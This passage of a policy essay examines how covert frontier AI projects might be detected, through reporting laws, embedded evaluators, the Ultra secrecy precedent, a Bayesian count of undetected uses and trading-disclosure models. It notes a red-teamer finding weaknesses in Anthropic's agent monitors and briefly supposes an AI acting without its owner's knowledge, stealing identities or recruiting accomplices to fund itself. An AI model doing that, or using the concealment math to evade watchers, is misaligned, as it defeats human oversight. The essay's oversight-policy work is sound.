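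| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025; not yet in effect | Much the same as California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; applies only to companies that sign it | A description of how the company uses a model, including to develop other models | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

According to the legal news site Mondaq, New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. California's law also covers the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that the law doesn't define the word. A company could therefore argue that a small team's use of a very powerful model wasn't extensive, even though one would expect a covert project to have a small team.

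Europe's rules are less certain. The Code of Practice helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, but *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) describes it as an open question whether the Act applies to a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper add that companies owe a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. A company that never sold its best model might only have to describe its safety policies in general terms.

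All of these rules rely on companies to describe themselves. Kwon and Casper found nothing in either American law that provides for an independent check on the reports, and they note that regulators have no reliable way to learn what internal systems exist. Companies can improve an internal model continuously, so there may be no obvious moment, such as a product launch, when a new report is due. An unscrupulous company could also skip the tests that would reveal a dangerous ability, then truthfully report having no such results.

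Even so, a false report gives investigators something definite to disprove, as the declarations did in arms control. Charnock and colleagues want companies to disclose how their internal models score on tests of AI research, and what share of their internal computing goes to those models. They suggest new scores after every major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. A sudden shift of computing power to internal use could show that a company has begun automating its research. News of the shift could also alarm competitors into doing the same, so Charnock and colleagues would give the more sensitive figures only to regulators or trusted outsiders.

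Employees are the people best placed to contradict a false report. California's law protects certain employees who report dangers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's law when they compared the two in January 2026. This difference could matter when few people know the secret. In the example with 30 people, raising each person's yearly chance of speaking from 1 percent to about 2.7 percent would raise the chance of a leak within six months to the one third needed for deterrence. Legal protection could plausibly have an effect of that size, though nobody has measured it. It would do less for staff on a project the president supports, since they might expect the government to treat them as traitors whatever the law said.

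Another approach is to embed outside evaluators in the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the company committed to doing this. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. These pledges are voluntary, so a company could withdraw just when it had something to hide.

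Outsiders have already made useful findings when companies gave them access. Charnock and colleagues describe how a staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents and found several weaknesses the company hadn't known about. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 records of what OpenAI's agents had done. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, although the trouble had begun in May.

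An embedded evaluator could miss a secret model if the company chose which models and teams the evaluator could see. To find one, the evaluator would need to see how the company used all of its computing power and to speak to staff without their managers present. Those private conversations would also let a worried employee tell somebody independent without going to the press.

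## Wartime codebreaking and the cost of using an advantage in secret

Using a secret advantage can give it away. Britain faced this problem for most of the Second World War, when codebreakers at Bletchley Park read many of Germany's most secret radio messages, producing intelligence the British called Ultra. Britain was the hider in this case, and Germany was the watcher. Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley and later studied the subject as an official historian, said in *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1993) that if Germany had confirmed its suspicions, making its ciphers safe would have been "not easy but not impossible".

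Every ship that Britain sank because of a decrypted message was a clue that somebody had read the message. Britain therefore limited how it used Ultra, so secrecy reduced the benefit it got from the intelligence, even though no outsider had imposed a penalty for secrecy.

### How Britain disguised its source

The first precaution was to tell very few people. USCIB's *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a formerly top-secret American review, describes the rules the two countries shared by the later part of the war. In the field, Ultra normally went no lower than army headquarters, and only to named senior officers. Units below that level received orders that left out the source. An order could not give the exact time, date or place of an enemy operation, in case the enemy captured the order.

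The Allies also gave the enemy other explanations for how they got their information. The rules called for reconnaissance before an attack on a specific target, and they let officers attribute information to prisoners, deserters or secret agents, some of them invented.

In November 1941 British forces destroyed two convoys taking fuel and supplies to Benghazi for Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. According to *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011), decrypts had given the convoys' precise routes and timings. Prime Minister Winston Churchill was alarmed to see a naval signal from Malta with details of a convoy. His intelligence chief, Stewart Menzies, reassured him that the signal was based on an aircraft sighting, which naturally matched the decrypts.

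Hinsley describes this as standard procedure in the Mediterranean. Before the British attacked a supply ship, one of their aircraft or submarines had to sight it and send a radio report that the Germans and Italians could intercept. This gave up some surprise, since a ship that noticed the aircraft could call for help. It also used up scarce flights. At times Malta had only three reconnaissance aircraft, and one sent to sight a convoy the British already knew about could not search for others.

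Later that month, a decrypt revealed that the tankers Maritza and Procida were carrying aircraft fuel to Benghazi. Churchill urged the navy to stop such ships, and British forces sank both tankers within 24 hours. During the same battle he told General Auchinleck, the British land commander, to pass Ultra intelligence into the battle zone only as statements on his own authority, with "not too close a coincidence". Auchinleck's subordinates would have to act on information without knowing how reliable it was.

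### What the disguise cost

Disguising intelligence made it less convincing. Early in the war, Britain passed off its best decrypts as reports from secret agents. USCIB recounts that some officials guessed the truth, while others threw the reports away as the "worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

Allies who did not know about Ultra had similar doubts. In 1944 and 1945 American officers told the French First Army that the German forces facing it were about a quarter of its size. The French thought the Germans had four times as many troops as they did. The Americans could not show them the evidence, and the French protested for about six months before beginning to trust the estimates.

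Britain also sent the Soviet Union summaries of Ultra, claiming that the information came from German officers through contacts in Switzerland. Churchill wanted to share more, but the officials who guarded Ultra resisted, partly because Germany was reading Soviet ciphers. None of the disguises could protect the secret from an insider, and for part of 1943 a Soviet agent at Bletchley was handing over decrypts without the officials' knowledge.

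A hider can lose most of the benefit of an advantage by guarding it too closely. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, American officials restricted access to their Japanese decrypts so tightly that many policymakers knew nothing about them. A congressional inquiry later complained that officials had treated the secret of the broken codes as more important than the information in the messages.

Britain kept much more of the benefit. Hinsley says British forces sank 40 to 60 percent of the ships sailing to North Africa in some periods. In an earlier lecture, Hinsley (1992) cites a calculation that steering Atlantic convoys away from German submarines saved about 350 ships in the second half of 1941. He believed Ultra shortened the war by at least two years, though he accepted that atomic bombs might have ended a longer war sooner. Even if he overestimated the value of his former employer's work,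 the limits that secrecy placed on using Ultra came nowhere near making it worthless.

### Was Coventry sacrificed?

The best-known story about protecting Ultra is probably false. In the story, Churchill knew in advance about the German air raid that devastated Coventry on 14 November 1940, and let it happen so that Germany would not suspect its ciphers had been broken. Plays and newspapers have repeated the claim, and Thompson (2025) was still rebutting it on the raid's 85th anniversary, in the Coventry Telegraph article *City sacrificed 'simply not true'*.

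According to the International Churchill Society (2013), decrypts had revealed by 12 November that Germany was planning a major raid called Moonlight Sonata, but not where it would strike. An Ultra report from the early hours of 15 November, reproduced on the website Ghost Bombers, still included the line "No details of target yet available". John Colville, one of Churchill's private secretaries, wrote that nobody knew the target until the Germans pointed their navigation beam at the city. Colville was loyal to Churchill, but the Ultra report supports his account.

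Historians who have examined the documents reject the story. *Ultra and Coventy* (1994), a mailing-list post, quotes David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, who calls it "pure myth" and cites the official history that Hinsley co-wrote. Colville did confirm the general policy of not arousing German suspicions for a short-lived gain, but Coventry is not evidence of how much Britain would sacrifice to uphold that policy.

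### How the Germans explained their losses

German and Italian commanders noticed that the British kept finding their ships, and concluded that Britain had about 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance force on Malta. It actually had 25 submarines and a few reconnaissance aircraft.

The use of Ultra was harder to disguise in the Atlantic, because an aircraft sighting can explain why a ship sank but not why a convoy stayed out of reach. Germany sent out more U-boats, but they found fewer convoys. Britain therefore spread rumours of a miraculous radar that could detect a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away, and told its pilots to repeat the rumours if captured and questioned.

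In September 1941 Karl Dönitz, the German U-boat commander, asked whether the enemy had broken his codes. The Naval Submarine League reports that the naval staff told him this did "not come into question", but authorised further precautions and an investigation. Hinsley describes a German inquiry in which the cipher experts ruled out a break in Enigma, the main German cipher machine, and the others settled on radar as the explanation.

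Stronger evidence arrived in 1943, when a spy in the American navy department reported that the Allies were reading U-boat messages. According to *Der Fall Wicher*, a study of the German investigations, Germany then made many changes to Enigma and how it used the machine. By 1944 German officials behaved as if the Allies could read Enigma messages, but they suspected traitors or captured keys (the secret machine settings). They never lost confidence in a second type of machine, whose messages the Allies were also reading.

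These mistakes were partly understandable. Hinsley thinks the Germans were nearly right to trust their ciphers, because breaking them regularly took machines far more advanced than anyone had built before. Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*, a review of a book on German intelligence, adds that the Germans put little effort into attacking the best Allied machines because they thought them unbreakable. They therefore had little experience that could have corrected their view of Enigma. The Germans also had reason to suspect radar, since better radar and direction-finding (locating a ship by its radio signals) did help the Allies defeat the U-boats in 1943.

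But some evidence did not fit these explanations. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, quotes Dönitz worrying that the enemy seemed to suspect an area where his U-boats had not used their radios for days. Direction-finding could not explain that, yet he went on to blame his losses on a new direction-finding system.

The Allies were slow to recognise that one of their own ciphers had been broken. The Independent reports that in March 1942 Germany broke Naval Cipher 3, which the Allies used for Atlantic convoys. Bletchley had discovered this by November, but the Admiralty did not replace the cipher until the following June. An American naval history, *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, dates the first American fears of a break to February 1943 and the proof to May.

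### How many times can a hider use its advantage?

Suppose an observer starts with prior odds o that a rival has a secret advantage, and raises the alarm once the odds pass T. By Bayes' rule, each use of the advantage multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, r. After n uses the odds are o × rⁿ, so the hider avoids the alarm as long as:

n ≤ ln(T/o)/ln r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and r is greater than 1. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and the observer raises the alarm when the odds rise above even, then o is 1/1,000 and T is 1. If each attack is 1.5 times as likely when the cipher is broken (r = 1.5), the hider can make 17 attacks without setting off the alarm. If reconnaissance flights make the attacks look more ordinary and lower r to 1.1, the hider can make 72.

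An observer may also act on a weaker suspicion if the precaution is cheap. Changing a cipher costs much less than accusing a government, so it could make sense at odds of only 1 to 50. The table shows how many uses the hider gets before each response:

| Likelihood ratio of each use | Uses if the observer acts above even odds | Uses if the observer acts above 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 |
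| 1.5 | 17 | 7 |
| 1.1 | 72 | 31 |
| 1.01 | 694 | 301 |

Precautions that took Germany little effort did hurt Britain. The Independent reports that Dönitz's worries led him to change the naval codes, even though he never established that Britain had broken them. Bletchley could not read the Atlantic U-boats' messages from February to December 1942, after they adopted a more complex Enigma machine.

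The model also shows why a hider might accept a heavy secrecy tax. Suppose an undisguised attack is worth 10 and a disguise halves its value to 5. With even odds as the threshold, the hider can make 17 undisguised attacks, worth 170 in total, or 72 disguised ones, worth 360. The disguise is worthwhile if each disguised attack keeps more than 17/72, or about 24 percent, of its value. But if there are only ten targets, the hider should attack them all without a disguise, because ten undisguised attacks would not raise the alarm.

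### What the model assumes

The formula's most important assumption is that each use of Ultra provides independent evidence. Once the Germans believed there was a huge reconnaissance force on Malta, they learned very little from another sighting, so Britain could use Ultra more often than the formula allows. But sightings can also reveal more together than separately. Each might look ordinary, while the full record shows that British aircraft hardly ever searched an empty stretch of sea. Britain therefore sent aircraft to search other areas too, partly to stop its own crews from noticing how often their searches succeeded.

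The model also assumes that the observer updates correctly on the evidence, which the German investigators did not. They started out thinking it very unlikely that anyone could read Enigma regularly, and the cipher experts who judged the evidence were defending their own system. A hider can't count on such errors, because a new investigator could reach the right answer from the same records alone.

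Each convoy that arrives safely is slight evidence that the cipher is secure. If each safe arrival multiplies the odds of a broken cipher by 0.95, two of them roughly cancel out one attack with a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Letting some targets pass can therefore lower suspicion as well as avoid raising it.

A leak can damage secrecy far more than a disguised attack. If a spy's report is 100 times more likely when the cipher is broken than when it is secure, the report raises the enemy's odds that the cipher is broken as much as about 48 disguised attacks would.

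Finally, the hider has to know roughly how suspicious the observer is. Britain was unusual in being able to read the Germans' messages about their own suspicions. On 6 March 1943 British troops used Ultra to defeat Rommel's attack at Medenine in Tunisia. Gilbert reports that three days later, decrypts showed the Germans were suspicious of how good Britain's intelligence was. Later evidence showed that they still did not suspect Enigma itself. A hider who could not tell what the observer suspected would have to leave a wider margin of safety, and so give up more of its advantage.

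### A hider who needs only one success

Britain accepted this secrecy tax because it wanted to keep using Ultra. A hider who needs only one decisive success can ignore what the observer works out afterwards. Even if that single use had a likelihood ratio of 100, it would raise the observer's odds that a hidden advantage exists only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and an alarm might come too late. The tax would therefore be very small for a government that built superintelligence for one surprise attack.

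A developer that used a secret AI model only for its own research would also avoid most of the tax, since its rivals would have no unexplained losses to investigate. The comparison with Ultra fits best when a covert project must repeatedly profit from its advantage in dealings with outsiders. Financial trading is an example, although a trader can hide its trades among ordinary ones.

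## Secret trading profits and how disclosure rules could reduce them

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, argued in a March 2026 social media post that a superhuman AI would make money fastest in the financial markets. *Wharton Professor Argues First AGI Would Be Kept Secret* (gentic.news, 2026), an AI-generated article, quotes him as saying that the first lab to build one "would almost certainly keep it quiet for as long as they could". He thought trading with it in secret would earn more than charging customers to use it.

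If Mollick is right, a company could fund a covert project through trading, without customers or new investors. But each successful trade would be a clue to the project's existence, as each use of Ultra intelligence was a clue that the Allies had broken German codes. This risk of exposure is a secrecy tax, and disclosure rules might increase it.

### What AI has earned from trading so far

AI has not yet reliably helped investors beat the market. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarises a study of 7,896 American hedge funds by Chen, Sialm and Xu. They counted a fund as AI-driven if its strategy description mentioned using AI techniques to predict prices and choose trades. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about half a percentage point a month. After that, their advantage was statistically indistinguishable from zero, even among early adopters.

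The earlier advantage probably came from AI. The researchers found that AI-driven funds earned about 35 basis points a month more than other funds run by the same firm, so good management alone doesn't explain the difference. But AI-driven funds held about $12 billion in 2024, so even their earlier advantage would bring in only about $720 million a year, far less than the $20 billion that the startup founder cited by Field and colleagues said AI companies must raise each year.

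These results are a poor guide to what a secret superhuman AI could earn. The data end in 2024, and a fund that concealed its use of AI would be in the comparison group. Still, the advantage faded as more funds adopted AI, which fits Mollick's argument that the first owner of a better method would want to keep it secret.

Even knowing the news in advance doesn't guarantee a profit. *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026), by the investment firm Elm Wealth, describes a game in which players saw, for example, Wednesday's front page and could bet at Monday's closing prices, before the events it reported. Each player had 15 chances to trade. The paid players broke even on average, and about one in six went bust, mostly because they sized their bets badly. Six very successful professional traders did fairly well. Elm Wealth also tested leading AI models, which struggled to profit too, according to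 The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket*.

A superhuman AI would presumably be better than these models at predicting prices and sizing its bets. It would also have to allow for the effect of its own orders on prices. *(Deep) Learning to Trade* (Gufler, Sangiorgi and Tarantino, 2025) trained AI traders in a simulated market and found that they learned to do this, although in some simulations they fell short of the best possible strategy. But even the best possible strategy can make only a limited profit, and the limit depends on the other traders in the market.

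### How an informed trader hides

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) calculates how much a trader can earn from private information before prices reveal it. In the model, an informed trader knows what a share will turn out to be worth. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to private information, such as needing cash for a house. Market makers set the price and take the other side of everyone's orders.

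The informed trader and the noise traders place their orders at the same time. The market makers see only the total, so they can't tell who ordered what. But they know that a large total purchase is more likely when the share is worth more than its current price, and they raise the price accordingly. Competition between them keeps their average profit at zero.

The model uses these symbols:

- v is the true value of the share, which only the informed trader knows.
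- p₀ is the price before trading, and p is the price at which the orders go through.
- Σ₀ is the variance of v, so √Σ₀ is the standard deviation, or roughly how far the true value tends to be from p₀.
- x is the informed trader's order, and u is the noise traders' combined order. Negative numbers are sales.
- σᵤ² is the variance of u, so σᵤ measures how much noise trading there is.
- β is how many shares the informed trader buys for each dollar by which the share is underpriced.
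- λ is the price impact, meaning how much the price rises for each extra share that people order.

In equilibrium, the informed trader's order is:

x = β(v − p₀), where β = √(σᵤ²/Σ₀)

The market makers set the price at:

p = p₀ + λ(x + u), where λ = ½√(Σ₀/σᵤ²)

The informed trader's expected profit, averaged over all the values the share might have, is:

½√(Σ₀σᵤ²)

Suppose a share trades at $50, its true value has a standard deviation of $2, and there are 100,000 shares of noise trading. The price then moves by $1 for every 100,000 shares traded. If the informed trader knows the share is worth $52, it buys 100,000 shares, which raises the price to $51 on average. It gains $1 on each share, or $100,000 in total. If it bought 200,000 shares, it would push the price up to $52 and gain nothing. Its profit is higher when the price is further from the true value, but the average is ½ × $2 × 100,000,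 which is also $100,000 a round.

### Why noise trading limits covert profit

Kyle describes noise trading as camouflage for the informed trader. If noise trading doubles, the informed trader can double its order without moving the price any further, and its profit doubles. If there is no noise trading, any order reveals the informed trader, and the profit falls to zero.

Greater intelligence can't remove this limit, because the informed trader in the model already knows exactly what the share is worth. A superhuman AI could earn more only by learning things the market is more uncertain about, or by trading more often or in more markets. If it could trade continuously instead of once, it would earn exactly twice as much from the same information, or $200,000 in the example. The very profitable Medallion fund has stayed small, and a common explanation is that larger orders would move prices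 too much.

The limit could still be high for a trader with private information about many companies. If an AI earned $100,000 a day trading the shares of each of 1,000 companies, it would make $25 billion over a year of 250 trading days, more than the startup founder's $20 billion. This assumes that the AI learns something new and valuable about each company every day. Noise traders would lose that $25 billion, and many of them would probably trade less or stop, leaving less trading to hide the AI's own. The model leaves this out because it treats noise trading as fixed.

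A rival with an equally good AI would reduce the profit further. If two traders both knew the true value and traded once, each would earn about $47,000 in the same model, instead of the $100,000 that one would earn alone. This supports Mollick's view that the first owner would want secrecy, but it also means the profits might last only as long as the owner's lead.

The market makers in the model know that an informed trader exists, and a covert AI might do better if they didn't. Suppose they underestimate the danger and set the price impact at half its proper level. The informed trader's average profit then doubles to $200,000 a round. Only $50,000 of this comes from the noise traders, and the market makers lose the other $150,000. They would soon notice such losses and raise the price impact. Unlike the German commanders, who misread their losses for years, market makers can protect themselves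 without knowing the cause.

### When traders have to publish what they did

American law already requires company directors, officers and large shareholders to report trades in their own company's shares (*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition*, 2011). *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades* (Huddart, Hughes and Levine, 2001) adds a similar rule to Kyle's model. After each of several rounds of trading, the informed trader must publish how much it bought or sold. In the model, this lowers the trader's profit and makes prices reflect its information sooner.

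Suppose there are two rounds, with 100,000 shares of noise trading in each. If the informed trader's first order depended only on the share's true value, the market makers could work out that value from the published order and correct the price before the second round, so the trader could earn nothing more. But if they trusted the published order completely, the trader could place a misleading order in the first round and exploit the false price in the second. The stable outcome is for the trader to add a random amount to its first order, a practice Huddart and colleagues call dissimulation.

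In *Kyle Meets Friedman*, Yan, Yang and colleagues developed a more general model that gives the size of this random amount. In the example, a trader who knows that the $50 share is worth $52 buys about 71,000 shares on average, but its order varies randomly with a standard deviation of the same size, so about 16 percent of the time it sells a share it knows is underpriced. Across all the values the share might have, a quarter of the trader's first-round trades go in the wrong direction. In the last round it trades on what it knows, because it has no future profit to protect.

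*Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (Gong and Liu, 2011) gives formulas for two rounds of trading without disclosure. Together with the formulas of Yan and colleagues, they imply that the insider's average profit is about $176,000 without disclosure and $141,000 with it, a reduction of about a fifth.

The loss is larger when the trader has more chances to trade. Here is the average profit if the total amount of noise trading over the whole period stays at 100,000 shares:

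| Rounds of trading | Profit without disclosure | Profit with disclosure | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $100,000 | $100,000 | None |
| Two | $124,000 | $100,000 | 19% |
| Continuous | $200,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

Disclosure removes the informed trader's gain from splitting its order into many small ones, because each small order then reveals some of the trader's remaining information. If the trader trades only once, disclosure comes too late to reduce its profit.

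This rule is the closest thing in economic theory to an imposed secrecy tax. It reduces the value of hidden knowledge without anyone having to prove that the trader has it. In the earlier inspection example, where the detection probability was 0.2, a tax of one half was just enough to deter the hider. But that tax applied to the hider's whole gain, and trading profits may be only part of what a company expects to gain from a covert AI project.

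An AI that kept learning new things would also lose less of its profit to disclosure. Yan and colleagues show that a trader who expects enough fresh information later has no reason to hold any back, so it doesn't make random trades. If half of the information arrives before each of the two rounds, instead of all of it at the start, the same kind of calculation gives a loss of about 11 percent rather than 19. A superhuman AI that made new discoveries every day would probably be closer to this case than to that of a company director who knows one secret.

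Disclosure helps honest traders (the model's "noise traders"), because the informed trader's profit comes from their losses. An order for 100,000 shares moves the price by 71 cents in each round with disclosure, compared with 92 cents in the first round and 83 cents in the second without it. Prices also become accurate sooner, reflecting half of the private information after one round rather than 31 percent.

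The random trades make an investigator's job harder, so a disclosure rule that makes secret trading less profitable could also make it harder to detect. Suppose an investigator examines a suspect's first trades in ten different shares. Without disclosure, an informed trader would always trade in the right direction, and ten correct trades would be 1,024 times more likely from that trader than from someone guessing. With disclosure, the informed trader would be right only three times in four. Eight correct trades out of ten would then be about 6 times more likely from the informed trader than from someone guessing.

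### How the rules might apply to AI

A covert AI company wouldn't have to report its trades as a company director does, because there would be no legal reason to treat it as informed. It might not be breaking insider-trading law either. FindLaw describes insider trading in general as trading while in possession of material nonpublic information, which it says is illegal in America under three basic theories. An AI's forecast from public data probably wouldn't count as such information. The position is less clear if a company knows that its own unreleased model will ruin a software firm and bets against that firm's shares.

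Rules to reduce covert profit would therefore have to cover many traders who have nothing to hide. Existing financial rules suggest some possible measures, although governments introduced them for other reasons, such as catching fraud:

| Measure | Does it exist? | Cost to the hider | Cost to honest traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registers of who really owns a company | Yes, in some countries, but with gaps | It can't easily spread its trades across shell companies | Paperwork and less privacy |
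| Reports on large traders to regulators | Yes, in the United States and elsewhere | It has to trade less or risk questions | Record-keeping, mostly by brokers |
| Public reports of positions | Yes, but usually quarterly for American investment managers; daily reports would be an extrapolation | Others learn from its trades, so it earns less | Rivals can copy their research or trade ahead of them |
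| Anti-money-laundering checks | Yes, in most countries | It needs a real person as its customer and a believable source of money | Delays, and sometimes a closed account |
| Penalties for using AI in trading without declaring it | No general rule; an extrapolation | It has to lie in writing and risks a fine | They may reveal useful methods, or be unsure what counts as AI |

Only public reports work like the disclosure rule in the model, because other traders have to see them before prices can change. The confidential reports mainly help regulators find the hider, so they raise the probability of detection rather than the secrecy tax. A fine for undeclared AI use acts as a larger penalty in the inspection game, because the hider pays it only if someone finds out, even though it falls only on those who hide their AI use.

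Timing matters as much as who sees the reports. A quarterly report will cost the hider very little if the information behind its trades is worth money for only a few days. Faster reports would cost the hider more, but they would also hurt honest investors. A pension fund that needs a month to sell a large holding would have to reveal the sale while it still held most of the shares. American managers can ask the regulator to delay publishing a position for reasons like this, and a hider could do the same.

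The model also treats private information as free. Real investors pay for research and would do less of it if everyone could copy the results. Disclosure could then make prices less accurate in the long run, even though it makes them more accurate in the model.

Traders already exploit gaps in the existing rules. Advisor Perspectives' *There's Something Fishy About Insiders' 'Other' Trades* (2024) discusses a study of American company insiders from 1991 to 2023. When insiders disposed of shares and reported it under a little-noticed code for "other" transactions, the disposals tended to come near the peak of the share price relative to the market. This pattern was much stronger than for their ordinary sales. Using the code may have let them avoid scrutiny while still filing a report.

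A threshold for reporting large trades would be as easy to evade as a treaty's threshold for registering data centres. *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026) describes how illegal insider traders hide by placing medium-sized orders among many others. It models a regulator whose probability of investigating can depend on the circumstances. This approach would be harder to evade than a fixed threshold.

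The duty to declare AI use may be the weakest of these measures. Chen, Sialm and Xu analysed over 116,000 disclosures from American investment advisers, in categories ranging from AI that makes investment decisions itself to a mention of AI in a list of risks. Almost any firm could truthfully say that it uses AI, so a declaration would be useful only if the firm had to name the model and specify what the model decides. NBER also reports no evidence that investors put more money into funds just because they disclosed AI use, so honest firms have little to gain from saying more.

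Researchers can sometimes infer the use of AI from reports meant for other purposes. *Generative AI and Asset Management* uses hedge funds' quarterly reports of their positions. It measures how much better ordinary financial data explains a fund's choices when combined with ChatGPT's conclusions from companies' conference calls. This works because anyone can run ChatGPT on the same calls. A watcher couldn't do the same with a secret model, because outsiders wouldn't know what it had concluded.

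People inside a trading firm could also expose a secret model. McCombs School of Business' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater makes a portfolio manager approve every trade its AI system suggests, and that D.E. Shaw keeps records of the instructions its staff give to AI. If regulators required practices like these, more people would see what a secret model was doing. But the rule would have to cover the AI company itself, which might trade with its own money and have no outside clients to protect.

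### Hiders who would avoid the tax

A state that funds its project from taxes doesn't need trading profits. The Soviet leaders didn't expect Biopreparat to pay for itself, and stricter rules for brokers would not deter a government building AI for military use. A government could also exempt its own project from the rules or tell its regulators not to investigate it.

The measures are more likely to affect a small group, or an AI system acting without its owner's knowledge. Neither could rely on a government budget, and both would need money to rent chips or pay accomplices. An AI can't pass an identity check as itself, so it would have to recruit a person, steal an identity or find a financial company that doesn't check. Each of these would increase its risk of being caught.

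A known AI company has easier ways to disguise its profits. It could advise a friendly hedge fund and record its share of the gains as consulting revenue. Its accounts would show a customer and a payment, but not that the money came from trading. An ownership register might show that the same people controlled both businesses, and an auditor could ask what the fund had received for its money. These checks would not help much if the fund were independent and wanted the advice.

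The company could also stop trading and earn money in another way, such as by using the secret model to write better software or design better chips and selling them as the work of its staff. Rules about trading wouldn't cover these profits. The rules would remove Mollick's fastest source of money, but a company with patient investors might manage without it.

Trading could also move to countries with weaker rules, but a smaller market would make this less profitable. An informed trader needs noise traders to hide among, and the largest markets have the most of them. Suppose a foreign market without disclosure has a quarter of the noise trading found in the United States. In the continuous version of the example, the hider would earn $50,000 there, compared with $100,000 in the United States with disclosure. It would gain by moving only if the foreign market had more than half as much noise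 trading as the American one.

Private contracts are a better way to avoid disclosure. A foreign bank can sell a client a contract that pays whatever an American share gains, and the bank will usually buy the share to protect itself. The purchase is then hard to spot among the other trades on the American market, and it appears in the bank's name. To prevent this, regulators would have to make banks identify the client behind each large contract, and foreign governments would have to cooperate.

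Technology that keeps orders private would increase secret trading profits. *The Privacy Subsidy* (2026) studies a market in which the market makers see orders only with random error added. In Kyle's single-round model, error as large as the noise trading itself would raise the informed trader's average profit from $100,000 to about $141,000. Honest investors may also have good reasons to want such privacy, so a ban would hurt them. According to *Market Fragmentation, Dissimulation, and the Disclosure of Insider Trades*, disclosure can make prices less accurate when trading is split between markets that already show enough of people's orders before they trade.

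### Keeping open development attractive

A secrecy tax changes a company's decision only if the company would then earn more by working openly. Suppose a company could earn 10 from trading with a covert model, or 6 by announcing the same model and selling access to it. A 50% tax would cut the covert gain to 5, so the company would do better to work openly. But if the rules for declared models were so burdensome that open development earned only 4, the company would still prefer secrecy. Detection would make secrecy less attractive, but the company would still compare it with working openly.

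Disclosure rules could place most of the burden on honest companies. A company that declares its model might face inspections, public criticism and demands to share what it has learned, while one that lies avoids all of this unless it is caught. Penalties for undeclared AI use therefore make most sense if companies that declare their models can legally trade with them without publishing their methods. Regulators could keep the details confidential and publish only the trades. Outsiders would lose some of the evidence they might want, but companies would still have a reason to tell the truth.

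## What unusual returns can show, from the Medallion fund and Madoff

If a company paid for a secret AI by trading, outsiders might notice its profits before anything else. Two investment records suggest how hard it would be to work out where those profits came from. Medallion, a fund in New York, has earned more than finance professors can easily explain. Bernard Madoff fabricated returns that were smoother than any honest manager's.

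### Medallion's returns

Medallion belongs to Renaissance Technologies, a secretive firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. Its yearly results became widely known in 2019, when the journalist Gregory Zuckerman published them in a book. The fund earned an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year. Whyte (2020), in *Famed Medallion Fund "Stretches . . . Explanation to the Limit," Professor Claims*, reports the finance professor Bradford Cornell's calculation that $100 growing at Medallion's rate would have become nearly $400 million, while $100 in the American stock market would have become $1,910. Even an investor who knew every month whether shares would beat government bills would have turned $100 into only about $331,000. Cornell also tested whether the fund's returns were a reward for taking well-known risks, and found no convincing explanation.

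In practice, nobody could have turned $100 into $400 million this way. Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, point out that Medallion limited its size and paid out profits, so most of the money could not keep growing inside the fund. If it had, the original $20 million would have become about $78 trillion. Guo and Liu calculate a growth rate of 31.8 percent a year from the fund's total profits of about $104 billion. This rate probably understates what investors gained, because it ignores anything they earned on the money paid out. Guo and Liu accept the yearly profits, such as $7.6 billion on $10 billion in 2018, and those are what a watcher would find surprising.

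Part of the explanation may be that Medallion makes a tiny average profit on a huge number of trades. Robert Mercer, who used to help run Renaissance, allegedly told a friend that the fund was right 50.75 percent of the time. If each trade wins or loses $1, the average gain is 1.5 cents. After 10,000 independent trades, the fund would be $150 ahead on average, with about a 7 percent chance of having lost money. After a million trades, it would be $15,000 ahead on average, with practically no chance of a loss. But a trading cost of one cent per trade would take two thirds of the profit. Campbell Harvey, a finance professor who commented on Cornell's paper, therefore suspects that Medallion trades unusually cheaply.

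Zuckerman puts more weight on leverage, which means investing with borrowed money. If a fund borrows $9 at 2 percent for each $1 of its own and earns 8 percent on the whole $10, it makes 80 cents, pays 18 cents in interest and keeps 62 cents, a 62 percent return on its own money. A 10 percent loss would wipe out that money, so leverage on this scale is sensible only for a fund with very steady results. Zuckerman also credits Renaissance with better data and more talented staff.

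Harvey adds that employees rarely leave and take the methods with them, and that Renaissance has refused to let Medallion grow too large. Medallion has been closed to outside money since 1993. Renaissance runs two other funds for outsiders, which use different strategies, and in 2018 they earned 8.5 and 3.2 percent while Medallion earned 76 percent.

A hedge fund consultant told Whyte that Cornell had made the wrong comparison. The consultant sees Medallion as more like a high-frequency trading company, a technology business that needs little capital, which would make a high percentage return less strange. This probably explains some of Medallion's high returns. But nobody Whyte interviewed could name a quantitative fund that had done as well for as long, and Renaissance declined to comment on any of these explanations.

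### Could it be luck, or AI?

Suppose 10,000 managers each have an even chance of beating the market in any year. After ten years, about 10 of them will have beaten it every year, because 10,000 divided by 2¹⁰ is 9.8. Anyone who heard only about those ten would think they were brilliant.

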